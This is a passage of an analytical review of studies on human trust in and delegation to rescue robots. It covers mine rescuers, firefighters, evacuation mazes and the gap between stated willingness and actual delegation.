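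The University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes* gives a simpler account, in which people condemn robots more than humans for saving the guilty pair. That fits some of the experiments but not the English-speaking one. People also didn't condemn robots more when a single guilty motorboater replaced the pair, perhaps because saving him didn't mean saving more people. The differences between judgments of robots and humans are also small compared with the effect of guilt, which lowered acceptability by 2.32 points in the English-speaking sample and 1.63 in the Czech one.

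Sundvall suggested to the university that people may excuse a human's poor moral decision as an understandable incident but see a robot's as a sign of faulty programming. This is plausible, because a human lifeguard with seconds to act may panic, whereas someone could have settled the robot's priorities months earlier. The experiments didn't test this idea, which would have required a robot whose designers had clearly made no mistake.

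Someone who thinks delegation depends on performance could reply that choosing the right person to save is part of performing well. That is a reasonable definition, but it means a single success rate can't measure performance. A robot that always saves the larger group would save more lives, but most of the Finnish respondents would think less of it. People would have to agree on whom a robot should save before they could say which of two robots performs better.

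### Rescue without a moral choice

The warehouse fire involves no choice between lives, because there is only one worker to save. If people object to robots mainly because they don't want machines to make that choice, the objection shouldn't apply there. *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction made by visitors to a public exhibit in Karlsruhe. One poster showed a child running into traffic, and many visitors wrote that the robot should stop the child at once. Another showed a young woman and an elderly man who both urgently needed care in a pandemic, and several visitors rejected the idea that a robot should decide who came first. The 65 notes illustrate the distinction but don't measure how common it is, because visitors followed the colour code for their answers too inconsistently for anyone to count votes.

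However, physical tasks can involve moral choices. When workers are on two floors, sending a robot that always starts at the bottom gives priority to the people downstairs. Sending a search drone that covers open ground first, because it flies better there, gives priority to people in the open. The person who sends the robot or drone may not notice that they have delegated a choice between people. Professional rescuers may also distinguish moral tasks from practical ones differently than visitors to an exhibit do.

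Responsibility is present in every rescue, even one that involves no moral choice between victims, because the commander has to answer for the worker's death. But no experiment here measured responsibility in a physical rescue. The closest is the puzzle experiment, where the task was practical and somebody else bore the consequences. In that experiment, people's estimates of their own performance predicted delegation better than the nature of the delegate did.

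None of these studies shows that responsibility matters more than performance, because none measured how much performance people would give up for the sake of responsibility. Suppose the crew saves 80 victims in 100, and a commander would normally switch to a robot that saves 82. If the prospect of a public inquiry makes her wait for a robot that saves 84, responsibility adds two percentage points to the success rate she requires, and her choice still depends mostly on performance. If she waits for one that saves 99, responsibility adds 17 points. This figure can't be calculated from the donation experiments because they gave no success rates, and the dot experiment produced only a small change.

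### Judging a robot's decision and delegating to it

The rescue-dilemma studies are also limited because participants judged what the robot did at the scene but never decided whether to send it. Someone may condemn a robot for saving the drunk pair and still send it next time, because a human lifeguard would not reach anyone in such cold water. People may also be reluctant to be the one who sends a robot, even if they approve of every choice it makes.

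Harsh judgements could discourage delegation indirectly, if commanders expect the public to blame them for whatever the robot does. The puzzle experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since participants were, if anything, lenient towards someone whose machine had failed. But those machines had only got a puzzle wrong, and people might be much less forgiving of a commander whose robot swam past a child to reach two drunk adults.

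A commander may also be able to keep the moral choice and delegate the rest. Before the robot enters the water, she could tell it to go to the fisherman first, much as the medics in Virginia kept the choice of where to run. Anyone who objects only to a machine choosing between people should then accept the robot if it swims as well as a lifeguard. Someone who still refuses must have another reason, such as doubt about its performance or a dislike of having a machine handle a person in danger.

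## What professional rescuers ask of a robot

Firefighters and mine rescuers depend on equipment in places where a breakdown can kill them, so they might demand more of a robot than the public does. They also know how dangerous the work is for humans, which could make them more lenient. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would have to offer rescuers and members of the public the same choice between a robot and a human crew, and tell them the success rate of each. Interviewers have mostly asked rescuers what they want from a robot, without saying how often a human would succeed at the same task. The answers show what rescuers worry about but only hint at how well a robot would have to perform relative to a human.

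### Mine rescuers and the one per cent

After a fire or explosion in a mine, rescue teams set up a base in fresh air and walk in from there with breathing apparatus and gas detectors, often without knowing whether the roof will hold. Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues (2026), in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, interviewed ten people about what they would want from a robot in such an emergency. Seven had taken part in a real one, which only an estimated 15% of certified mine rescuers in the United States ever do. The other three knew the work from training and drills. Participants recommended one another to the researchers, so their opinions may be more alike than those of ten rescuers picked at random.

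Several participants said they would trust a robot once they had evidence. A director of mining and industrial extension, who had never been on a real rescue, wanted to see the trials and check that the robot had been accurate. There was also a request for tests in dust and smoke. One participant thought a robot would need no further checking once it had a history, and that after a successful mission "the idea is to use it".

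One successful mission is weak evidence that a robot is reliable, because a robot that fails half of its missions has an even chance of succeeding on any one of them. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a rescue service would need to see about 300 missions in a row without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The United States has had only a handful of underground mine disasters in the past decade, so a record that long could come only from trials.

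Another participant was just as strict, trusting nothing electronic and saying that a failure rate of 1% was "not acceptable". If the warehouse crew fails 20 times in 100, someone who turns down a robot that fails once in 100 has a required margin above 19 points. Bakzadeh and colleagues give no failure rate for human mine rescuers, but people in other search tests had failure rates well above 1%. Medics without technical help missed about half of the victims in the DARPA Triage Challenge final, and two expert operators directing robots around an Australian test course missed 6 of 96 objects.

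The participant may have been comparing the robot with other equipment rather than with a human. Suppose each member of a five-person team wears breathing apparatus that fails on 1% of missions. At least one set will fail on about 5% of missions (1 − 0.99⁵), and a rescuer has good reason to call that unacceptable. That standard makes less sense for a robot that goes in instead of the team. If the robot breaks down, no rescuer is hurt, and the team can usually still go in, though with less time.

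Mine rescuers have also seen robots fail. At the Sago mine in 2006, a robot called Wolverine got its tether entangled and lost power within the first 40 feet. At Beaconsfield in Australia the same year, rescuers could not use a robot because the passages were too tight and irregular. Another robot failed at Crandall Canyon in 2007 because of dust and unstable ground. Bakzadeh and colleagues trace their participants' distrust to failures like these. Their interpretation is plausible, since one participant recalled a tethered robot that the team had to go around, and another said that "we've never been successful with a robot yet". However, the three failures are almost 20 years old and are weak evidence of how a current robot would perform.

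### Information from robots, decisions from humans

Firefighters were more enthusiastic, at least about some tasks. For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 23 people from three fire services in the UK and Spain. Most were firefighters, but one group included people who worked in IT, media and management. The researchers explained swarms, large groups of robots that each follow simple rules, and described four possible uses, from mapping a burning building to putting out a forest fire.

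Afterwards, 20 of the 23 thought that robots could be very or extremely useful, and all but one said they were very or extremely likely to accept a robot's help. More than half ticked information tasks such as locating victims and mapping, while far fewer ticked clearing the way, extinguishing fires or rescuing victims. In discussion, some imagined robots rescuing people from cliffs or water, but firefighters sometimes can't reach these places, so we can infer little from this about how much better than humans a robot would have to be.

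Fifteen participants preferred semi-autonomous robots. Semi-autonomy was also the most popular choice before the workshop, and most of those who had wanted full human control changed their minds during it. The participants still did not want robots to make decisions on their own. Their example was a robot that opens a window and lets in air, which feeds the fire and changes its course. A robot could open every window correctly and still endanger someone two floors up, and its success rate at opening windows would not measure that harm.

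One participant also worried that a robot might help a thousand times and then lose a building or a life, leading to headlines about firefighters who sat outside while robots got it wrong. Taken literally, that is a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the rate the mine-rescue participant rejected, although the speaker was surely not proposing a threshold. The participant called it a corporate risk that the service would probably refuse until people understood the technology better, and expected the press to be much harsher on a fire service than people in the German puzzle experiment were on someone whose machine had failed. Participants also wanted robots to store timestamped data for internal investigations, which would help a service explain what had gone wrong.

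Responders seem far more tolerant of errors when a robot only provides information. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 firefighters, medics, commanders and other responders in eight countries about a robot's description of a scene, such as what the objects are, how far away they are and what risks they pose. On average, the 20 who specified an accuracy level wanted 67.8% to find this information useful and 74.6% to trust it.

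These figures are compatible with the demand for a failure rate below 1%, because a responder can check a report or ignore it. Suppose a crew knows that a victim is in one of two rooms, has no better information about which one, and has time to search only one. By guessing, the crew would find the victim half of the time. With a robot that picks the right room 75% of the time, the crew would find 25 more victims in every 100 such searches. But if the same robot reported that a building was empty and nobody checked, its errors could be fatal.

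The other two respondents gave conditions instead of a number. One would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew what it was. The other thought the requirement depended on the situation, but wanted such sensors to do better than human perception. That would require a positive margin, though this is one person's view. The averages may be too low to represent responders in general, since Ruan and colleagues recruited through their professional contacts and most respondents already viewed robots favourably.

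Like the firefighters, one mine-rescue participant wanted a robot to provide data but not make decisions ("data—yes, decision-making—no"). Another wanted to control the robot's actions "unless I'm desperate". Someone who gives up control only when desperate is comparing the robot with what humans can still do, which fits the view that people delegate based on how well a robot performs relative to humans.

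Decisions can also be divided by their moral content. One proposal for firefighting gives morally sensitive decisions to a human and leaves the rest to the robot. In the warehouse, the robot would choose its own way up the stairs but would have to consult the commander if it found a second worker. Morally sensitive decisions are hard to recognise. Opening a window, for example, looks like a technical step but becomes morally sensitive if somebody is trapped above it. Asking too often wastes time, but a robot that asks too seldom ends up choosing between people by itself. Poor radio contact, which the firefighters in the workshops reported in many of the places they work, may also prevent the robot from asking. The group that discussed the proposal had only five experts, who could point out problems with it but were too few to show how many firefighters would accept it.

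### Operators with working robots

People who direct real robots can find out whether their control improves the result. The operators of the 16 search missions described earlier came to trust their robots more after watching them work alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* also measured how much the operators contributed. The missions followed the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves. Four were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards, and the other twelve formed a controlled comparison.

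In each of those twelve runs, three or four ground robots had half an hour to find 16 objects, including a mannequin that represented a survivor. An operator could set priorities, give the robots tasks or steer them in six of the runs, while the robots explored on their own in the other six.

| Result over six runs | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
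| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |

The robots alone therefore found about 84% of the objects, about 9 percentage points less than with an operator. The 84% appears to include two objects confirmed after time had run out. Most of the gap came from a single pair of runs, in which the robots found 7 objects alone and 14 with an operator. On their own, they failed to get past a narrow gap and missed much of the course beyond it. In three of the other five pairs, the robots found at least as many objects alone as with an operator. The average doesn't show that operators added little on an easy course but a great deal when the robots got stuck.

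Operators who were free to take over spent 70% of the mission time in directed autonomy, a mode in which the robots work by themselves but the operator can assign tasks or mark areas to search first. The robots worked without any direction for another 12%, and operators rarely steered by hand. This resembles the semi-autonomy that most of the firefighters had asked for.

After watching the autonomous runs, one operator said that the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for". An operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots had taken control, rolled them over and damaged them. But one operator thought that the system's reliability was "still not there". One operator wanted to intervene more often on a day when he was in a worse mood, but he wasn't sure whether the cause was his mood or a harder course.

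The trust findings come from interviews with just two operators. Both had studied mechatronics and had directed or helped direct about 100 such runs, but nothing in the study suggests that either had worked as a rescuer. Even in the autonomous runs, an operator had to confirm each object because the detection software raised so many false alarms, so the two were never asked to leave everything to the robots.

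Gabrecht (2016) reached a more discouraging conclusion in the doctoral thesis *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*: only a robot with an average of 97% reliability improved on manual operation, and no such robot existed yet. In the experiment, people searched a simulated disaster site with a virtual robot. Thirteen had to steer it and mark targets themselves. Another 39, in three groups, could leave both jobs to the robot and take over whenever they liked. Their robots had no lapses, one lapse or two lapses per search, depending on the group.

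| Robot | Targets that person and robot found together |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 86% |
| Semi-autonomous, two lapses | 88% |
| Semi-autonomous, one lapse | 91% |
| Semi-autonomous, no lapses | 97% |

The 97% seems to be what people achieved with an error-free robot, not the robot's own reliability. The results don't show a threshold either. Only the group with the error-free robot did significantly better than the manual group, but the share of targets found rose steadily as the robot improved, and groups of 13 are too small to rule out a benefit from the less reliable robots. The analysis also appears to have treated each person's three searches as the work of three different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

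The participants were students, university staff and members of the public, so the experiment can't show what rescuers would do. In the most complex scenes, though, participants overlooked some of the robot's mistakes because they had missed the same targets themselves, which gave them less reason to take over. A commander who insists on a human supervisor may therefore gain little protection against the robot's mistakes in a cluttered, smoky building, where she would want it most.

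### Where the caution comes from

Rescuers' caution about robots probably depends more on what they have seen robots do than on how familiar they are with them. Gabrecht took a course in searching collapsed buildings with eleven firefighters, none of whom had used a rescue robot. On a scale from 0 for the most positive attitude to 100 for the most negative, their median was 43, so inexperience had not made them hostile. The mine-rescue participants who distrusted robots most described bad experiences with them, while the search operators grew more confident after good ones. In the survey of first responders, those with more than ten years in the field were more optimistic about the technology than those with less experience, but only about seven respondents had worked that long.

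Some reluctance to use a robot may have more to do with setup time than with trust. During one exercise, Gabrecht's trainees had to look through a hole in a concrete wall. Their search camera would have taken two or three minutes to start, so they pushed a phone through the hole and took a picture instead. A robot with an excellent record could also go unused if it takes too long to unpack.

The wish for control is harder to judge. Bakzadeh and colleagues assumed that rescuers would keep command of the robot, so their interviews can't show how many would give it up. The firefighters said they rejected autonomous decisions because one action can change the whole fire. The search operators mostly took over to save time or get a robot out of trouble. These are practical reasons, so neither group necessarily valued control for its own sake, as the people who paid to keep choosing between shapes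 seem to have done. To separate the two motives, a researcher could let firefighters choose between a robot they can override and one with a better record that they can't.

The rescuers' own words best fit the explanation that they know what harm failures can do. They named specific ways a robot could make things worse, and a person who has never fought a fire might not think of the window. But rescuers also know the dangers of sending people. In another exercise that Gabrecht describes, an alarm warned five rescuers that a collapsed building was about to give way further, and they left a casualty strapped to a stretcher in a narrow tunnel. They were following a rule that puts the rescuer's own safety first, then the team's, and then the task, which includes saving casualties.

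That rule values a rescuer's life above a victim's. Under the expected-deaths benchmark, this weighting means that a robot that goes in alone can perform worse and still be acceptable. Firefighters in the workshops also wanted robots wherever a human would be in danger, such as around hazardous materials. The same professional could therefore demand more of a robot that works beside the crew than of one that replaces it.

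It is still unclear whether rescuers set a higher bar than the public. The two strictest demands came from one person in ten and one in 23, and neither of them had to choose between a robot and a human. About half of the German students given a grave scenario also turned down an algorithm they knew to be better than the experts, so professional rescuers are not the only people who are strict. There is firmer evidence that rescuers' demands depend on the task. They accept frequent errors in a report they can check but very few in an action they can't undo.

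## Why stated willingness and actual delegation differ

A mine rescuer who says in an interview that a 1% failure rate is too high might still send the robot when the roof is about to fall. To measure how often people act against what they said, a researcher needs both a statement and a choice from the same people, or statements from one randomly chosen half of a group and choices from the other. Among the experiments that come close to this design, those most like a rescue recorded whether people used a robot and whether they said they trusted it.

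### Two rounds in a maze

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online workers find the exit of a simulated office building twice. Before each round, participants chose whether to follow a robot or search alone. This choice is closer to delegation than the mock fire was, because participants could decline the robot's help in advance, although those who accepted it still steered themselves.

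An efficient robot led participants straight to the exit within 30 seconds. A circuitous one tried many routes and could take 90 seconds, and an incorrect one went to a corner without an exit and stopped. Participants had the same kind of robot in both rounds, but nobody told them this.

In the bonus version, 106 people could earn up to $1 per round. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. Participants read that people without a robot typically earned about $0.50. In the emergency version, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". They read that about half of people survived without a robot, and they received the same pay regardless of the outcome.

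In the first round, 85% of participants chose the robot in the bonus version and 70% in the emergency version. The researchers then followed only those who had chosen it, 90 in each version.

| Version | Robot in the first round | Used it again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Efficient | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Bonus | Circuitous or incorrect | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Emergency | Efficient | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
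| Emergency | Circuitous or incorrect | 30 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

After a poor first round, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points in both versions, from about nine in ten to a little over one in three in the emergency version. Use of the poor robots fell by 50 points in the emergency version but by only 30 in the bonus version, where the difference in use between poor and efficient robots could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no detectable difference.

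Curiosity was the most common reason people gave for using a poor robot again. It came up 15 times among the 42 who did so in the bonus version and 13 times among the 30 who did so in the emergency version. Others thought the robot would do better next time, or still preferred it to searching alone. Someone in a burning building is unlikely to follow a robot out of curiosity, so more people may abandon a poor robot in a real fire than did in the mazes.

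Half of the emergency group gave up on a robot after seeing it fail once, which may have been reasonable because they knew almost nothing else about it. By the formula for Bayes' rule given earlier, a person who initially thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should, after one failure, prefer working alone with a 50% chance of success if her initial estimate carries less weight than two and a half observed attempts. A commander who has seen the robot succeed 40 times has much less reason to give up on it after one failure.

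The 2015 report by Robinette and colleagues attributes the loss of half the users to a single failure, but it describes the same 235 people, so it does not independently confirm the result. The simulated office evacuation in which the researchers tested apologies provides separate support. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that this earlier work also found a sharp drop in trust after a mistake.

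### What a correlation of +0.745 means

The researchers measured the correlation between reported trust and the choice to use the robot in the second round. It would be +1 if everyone who reported trust used the robot and everyone else went alone, and 0 if people who reported trust used the robot as often as everyone else. The correlation was +0.745 in the emergency version and +0.422 in the bonus version.

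In the emergency version, 48 of the 59 people who used the robot said they had trusted it, as did one of the 31 who went alone. (The published table seems to put one participant in the wrong group, and correcting this makes the counts reproduce the correlation.) People's statements therefore matched their choices in 78 of 90 cases. In the bonus version they matched in 63, and most of the other participants used the robot without reporting that they trusted it.

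Squaring the correlation gives about 0.56, so reported trust statistically accounts for 56% of the variation in choices and leaves 44% unexplained. Part of the correlation arises because an efficient robot gives people a reason both to trust it and to use it. Robot efficiency doesn't explain all of it, since the correlation is still about +0.69 among the 60 people with poor robots.

A bigger problem is that participants reported their trust after the second round, when they had already made their choice and seen how it turned out. Someone who had just followed the robot might say she trusted it because that would explain her choice. One survey item was even about whether participants' decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it. Trust is also different from stated willingness. Nobody asked participants before the first round whether they would keep using a robot that had failed,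 so the correlation cannot establish how well such an answer predicts behaviour.

### Complying without trust

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) studied brief encounters by asking people why they would comply with a robot, rather than whether they trusted it. Participants imagined an unfamiliar robot asking them to follow it during a fire alarm, hand over their ID or unplug another robot's internet cable. In one pilot study, 46 people recruited at a university watched videos of the requests. In another, 50 people answered online. A third, also with 50 people, compared different assurances the robot could give.

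In the fire scenario, 79% said they would follow a small wheeled robot and 93% said they would follow a semi-humanoid one. In the online group, 94% said they would follow the robot. Far fewer, between 25% and 38%, said they would hand over their ID. Some of those who would follow the robot in a fire said they didn't know where else to go. Others made up a role for the robot, such as checking that visitors were allowed to be there, which may have helped them justify a decision they had already made.

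Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that following a robot shows trust only if a person feels at risk and free to refuse. They therefore doubt that the mock fire measured trust, since people may have felt they had no choice. But their own studies cannot show how often people comply without trust, because the studies did not include a trust questionnaire and nobody actually had to follow a robot. As a rough estimate from the mazes, 19% of those who used the robot in the second round of the emergency version, and 34% in the bonus version, did not report trusting it.

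### What could push statements and choices apart

People who feel in danger are probably more willing to follow a robot if it is the only help in sight, because fear leaves them less attention for its record. Merely imagining danger may make people less willing. In the first round, the share of people who took the robot was 15 percentage points lower in the emergency maze than in the bonus maze, and many participants wrote that they did not want to put their life in a machine's hands. In *When should a robot apologize*, participants who faced no emergency split almost evenly, much as if they had chosen at random, so a choice made calmly may be a poor predictor of what the same person would do under threat. But the split would also be even if half of the participants firmly wanted the robot and half firmly didn't.

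Survey respondents lose nothing by refusing a better robot. When the choice has consequences, people should delegate more to a robot that outperforms the alternative and less to one that performs worse. The bonus maze doesn't show this clearly, since 70% chose a poor robot again although they thought it could cost them money. But only about half of those participants ranked money as their main motive, and the rest named time or fun. Real consequences also make people responsible for the outcome. In the donation experiments, making the donation real raised delegation to an AI but lowered delegation to a human.

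People with little time to think will probably choose the option that needs the least thought. For an evacuee, that may be following a robot that points at a door, and for a commander, it may be sending a crew she has often sent before. Time pressure could therefore increase or reduce delegation to a robot. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports different reactions to time pressure among 21 chess players who shared each move with an AI. One partner picked the type of piece and the other picked the move. When short of time, one player let the AI pick the piece to avoid having to predict its move, while another picked the piece and let the AI finish because that was faster.

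People may choose differently after reading a robot's success rate than after watching it complete a handful of missions. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five missions without a failure (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Someone who watches five successes may delegate more readily than the 90% rate justifies, while someone who sees a failure on the first mission may delegate less. In the mazes, one bad round was enough to put off half of the emergency group. People may also pay less attention to figures in a crisis. In Weerawardhana and colleagues' imagined fire, 12 of 50 participants gave the top score to a robot that just repeated its instruction and 8 gave it to one that quoted a statistic, although the average scores were close. One participant wrote that "being told statistics doesn't seem important when in need of evacuation".

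People might delegate slightly more to a good robot when they are choosing for others. In the dot experiment, being responsible for a group made people somewhat more willing to leave the decision to reliable experts. Participants in the maze, mock fire and imagined ambulance call studies decided only for themselves, so those studies don't show what a commander would do for a trapped worker.

A commander may also approve of a policy and then depart from it during a fire. Over 100 fires with one victim each, a robot that saves 85% of victims saves five more than a crew that saves 80%. In a single fire, if the two succeed or fail independently, there is a 17% chance that only the robot would have saved the victim and a 12% chance that only the crew would have. Otherwise, the choice makes no difference to the victim. A commander deciding about a single fire should therefore find a small lead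 less persuasive and, if habit favours the crew, be less likely to delegate to the robot.

Before playing in the chess study, 14 of the 21 players said they would let a stronger partner choose the piece, and 13 said they would choose it themselves with a weaker or equal partner. The AI's strength never changed, so a player who followed such a rule and judged the AI correctly would have kept the same role all game, but players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. They may still have followed their own rules, because nobody told them how strong the AI was, and some lost faith in it after a blunder. Nargund and colleagues also don't compare each player's statement with that player's moves, and both roles meant delegating half of the decision.

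### Why people dropped one robot and followed the other

In the emergency maze, half of the people with a poor robot stopped using it. In the main mock fire, all 13 people followed the robot after it had guided them badly. If the rate of following had been 50%, as in the maze, the chance of all 13 doing so would have been about one in 8,000. Chance therefore does not explain the difference, but the two settings differed in many ways besides how realistic the danger was.

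| | Emergency maze | Mock fire |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated building on a computer | Real building with smoke and an alarm |
| Participants | Online workers, average age 32 | Mostly college students |
| Robot's presence | On a screen | In the same building |
| Earlier failure | In the same escape task, usually costing "survival" | On the way to a meeting room, without harm |
| First use of the robot | Participants chose it | Experimenters asked them to follow it |
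| Moment of decision | Between rounds, with no clock running | During the alarm |
| Alternative to the robot | Searching alone, with about half surviving | A known way out through smoke |
| Choice | Whether to have a guide at all | Whether to go where the robot pointed |

In a Georgia Tech announcement reposted by I-Connect007, the mock-fire researchers contrast their result with simulations that lacked a realistic emergency. Their time-pressure explanation may be right, but the difference could also come from the situations participants faced. Someone who cares only about getting out has more reason to stop relying on a robot that has just failed to find an exit than one that got lost on the way to a meeting, and more reason to follow a robot when the alternative is a smoky hallway. Such a person would behave as participants did in both experiments, even if she reacted to real and simulated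 danger in the same way.

The virtual-reality emergency does not establish whether simulations produce less following than real smoke. In it, 59% of participants followed an error-prone robot, close to the 50% in the maze, which suggests that they do, but the robot's directions were also plainly dangerous. Robinette and colleagues say it is difficult to determine whether a virtual or a physical test comes closer to a real emergency. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still described people as tending to overtrust robots. The maze results suggest that this tendency is weaker when the robot has failed at the same task and people can decide beforehand to go without it.

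Researchers could test which difference matters by changing one at a time. They could let the robot fail in an evacuation drill before the mock fire, or leave the familiar exit free of smoke. If volunteers still followed the robot in both cases, the realism of the danger would be a better explanation.

### Comparing a survey with an experiment

To show a gap between what people say and what they do, a survey and an experiment must involve the same task. The maze and the mock fire both recorded behaviour, so comparing them can't show this gap. About half of the respondents in the ambulance surveys were negative about the autopilot, while 37 of 42 people followed the robot in the mock fire. Because the tasks differed, these results don't establish that people reject robots in surveys but accept them in emergencies.

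Let S_A be the share who say yes to the survey's task, S_B the share who would say yes to the experiment's task if asked, and D_B the share who do it. The observed difference then has two parts:

D_B − S_A = (D_B − S_B) + (S_B − S_A)

Only part of the difference between stated willingness and actual delegation is a gap between saying and doing. The rest comes from comparing different tasks. Suppose 50% of respondents say they would accept the ambulance (S_A) and 88% follow the robot in the mock fire (D_B). If 94% would say they'd follow a robot in a fire, as in the online pilot, the 38-point difference consists of −6 points for the gap between saying and doing and +44 for the change of task. People would then follow a robot slightly less often than they say they would. The −6 is not a measurement, because the 94% came from other people, who imagined a different scene and a robot with no record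 of failure.

Stated willingness can vary widely between groups and presentations. When shown Weerawardhana and colleagues' videos, 88% of participants said they would unplug the cable for the small robot and 66% for the semi-humanoid one, with perhaps 15 people behind each figure. In the online group, only 32% said they would. Comparing one of these groups with a laboratory experiment could therefore show a large gap, a small one or none, depending on the group chosen.

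The main studies differ in almost every respect that matters for such a comparison:

| Task | Who decided | Human comparison given | Performance shown or experienced | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency maze | Online workers, for themselves | About half survive alone | One round experienced | Choice of guide, reported trust | 50% reused a poor robot, 97% an efficient one |
| Bonus maze | Online workers, for themselves | About $0.50 alone | One round experienced | Same, with money at stake | 70% and 83% |
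| Mock fire | Volunteers, for themselves | None | Guidance to a room experienced | Compliance | 37 of 42 followed |
| Virtual-reality emergency | Students, for themselves | None | Two wrong turns experienced | Compliance | 59% followed |
| Imagined fire alarm | University and online participants, for themselves | None | None | Stated compliance | 79–94% would follow |
| Drone search | Online players, for themselves | None | Five searches shown | Delegation in a game | Rose with rated capability |
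| Tower building | Italian adults, for themselves | None | One success or failure shown | Stated willingness, 1 to 5 | 3.91 after success, 2.64 after failure |
| Service for customers | German students, in a business role | Experts succeed 60% of the time | Algorithm's 70% shown | Choice with a bonus | 39% chose the experts |
| Charity donation | Participants, for children | None | None | Delegation, real or imagined | 27.8% to an AI, 18.3% to a human |

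The bonus maze and the German experiment come closest to measuring the gap, because participants in both learned how well humans do and made a choice that seemed to affect their pay. But they weren't asked beforehand what they would choose. A fire service could measure the gap by splitting its commanders at random and giving both halves the same success rates for the robot and the crew. One half would say which they would send into the warehouse, and the other half would have to send one in a drill they believed was real. If the two halves' choices differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would be a gap between saying and doing, at least for that task and those commanders.
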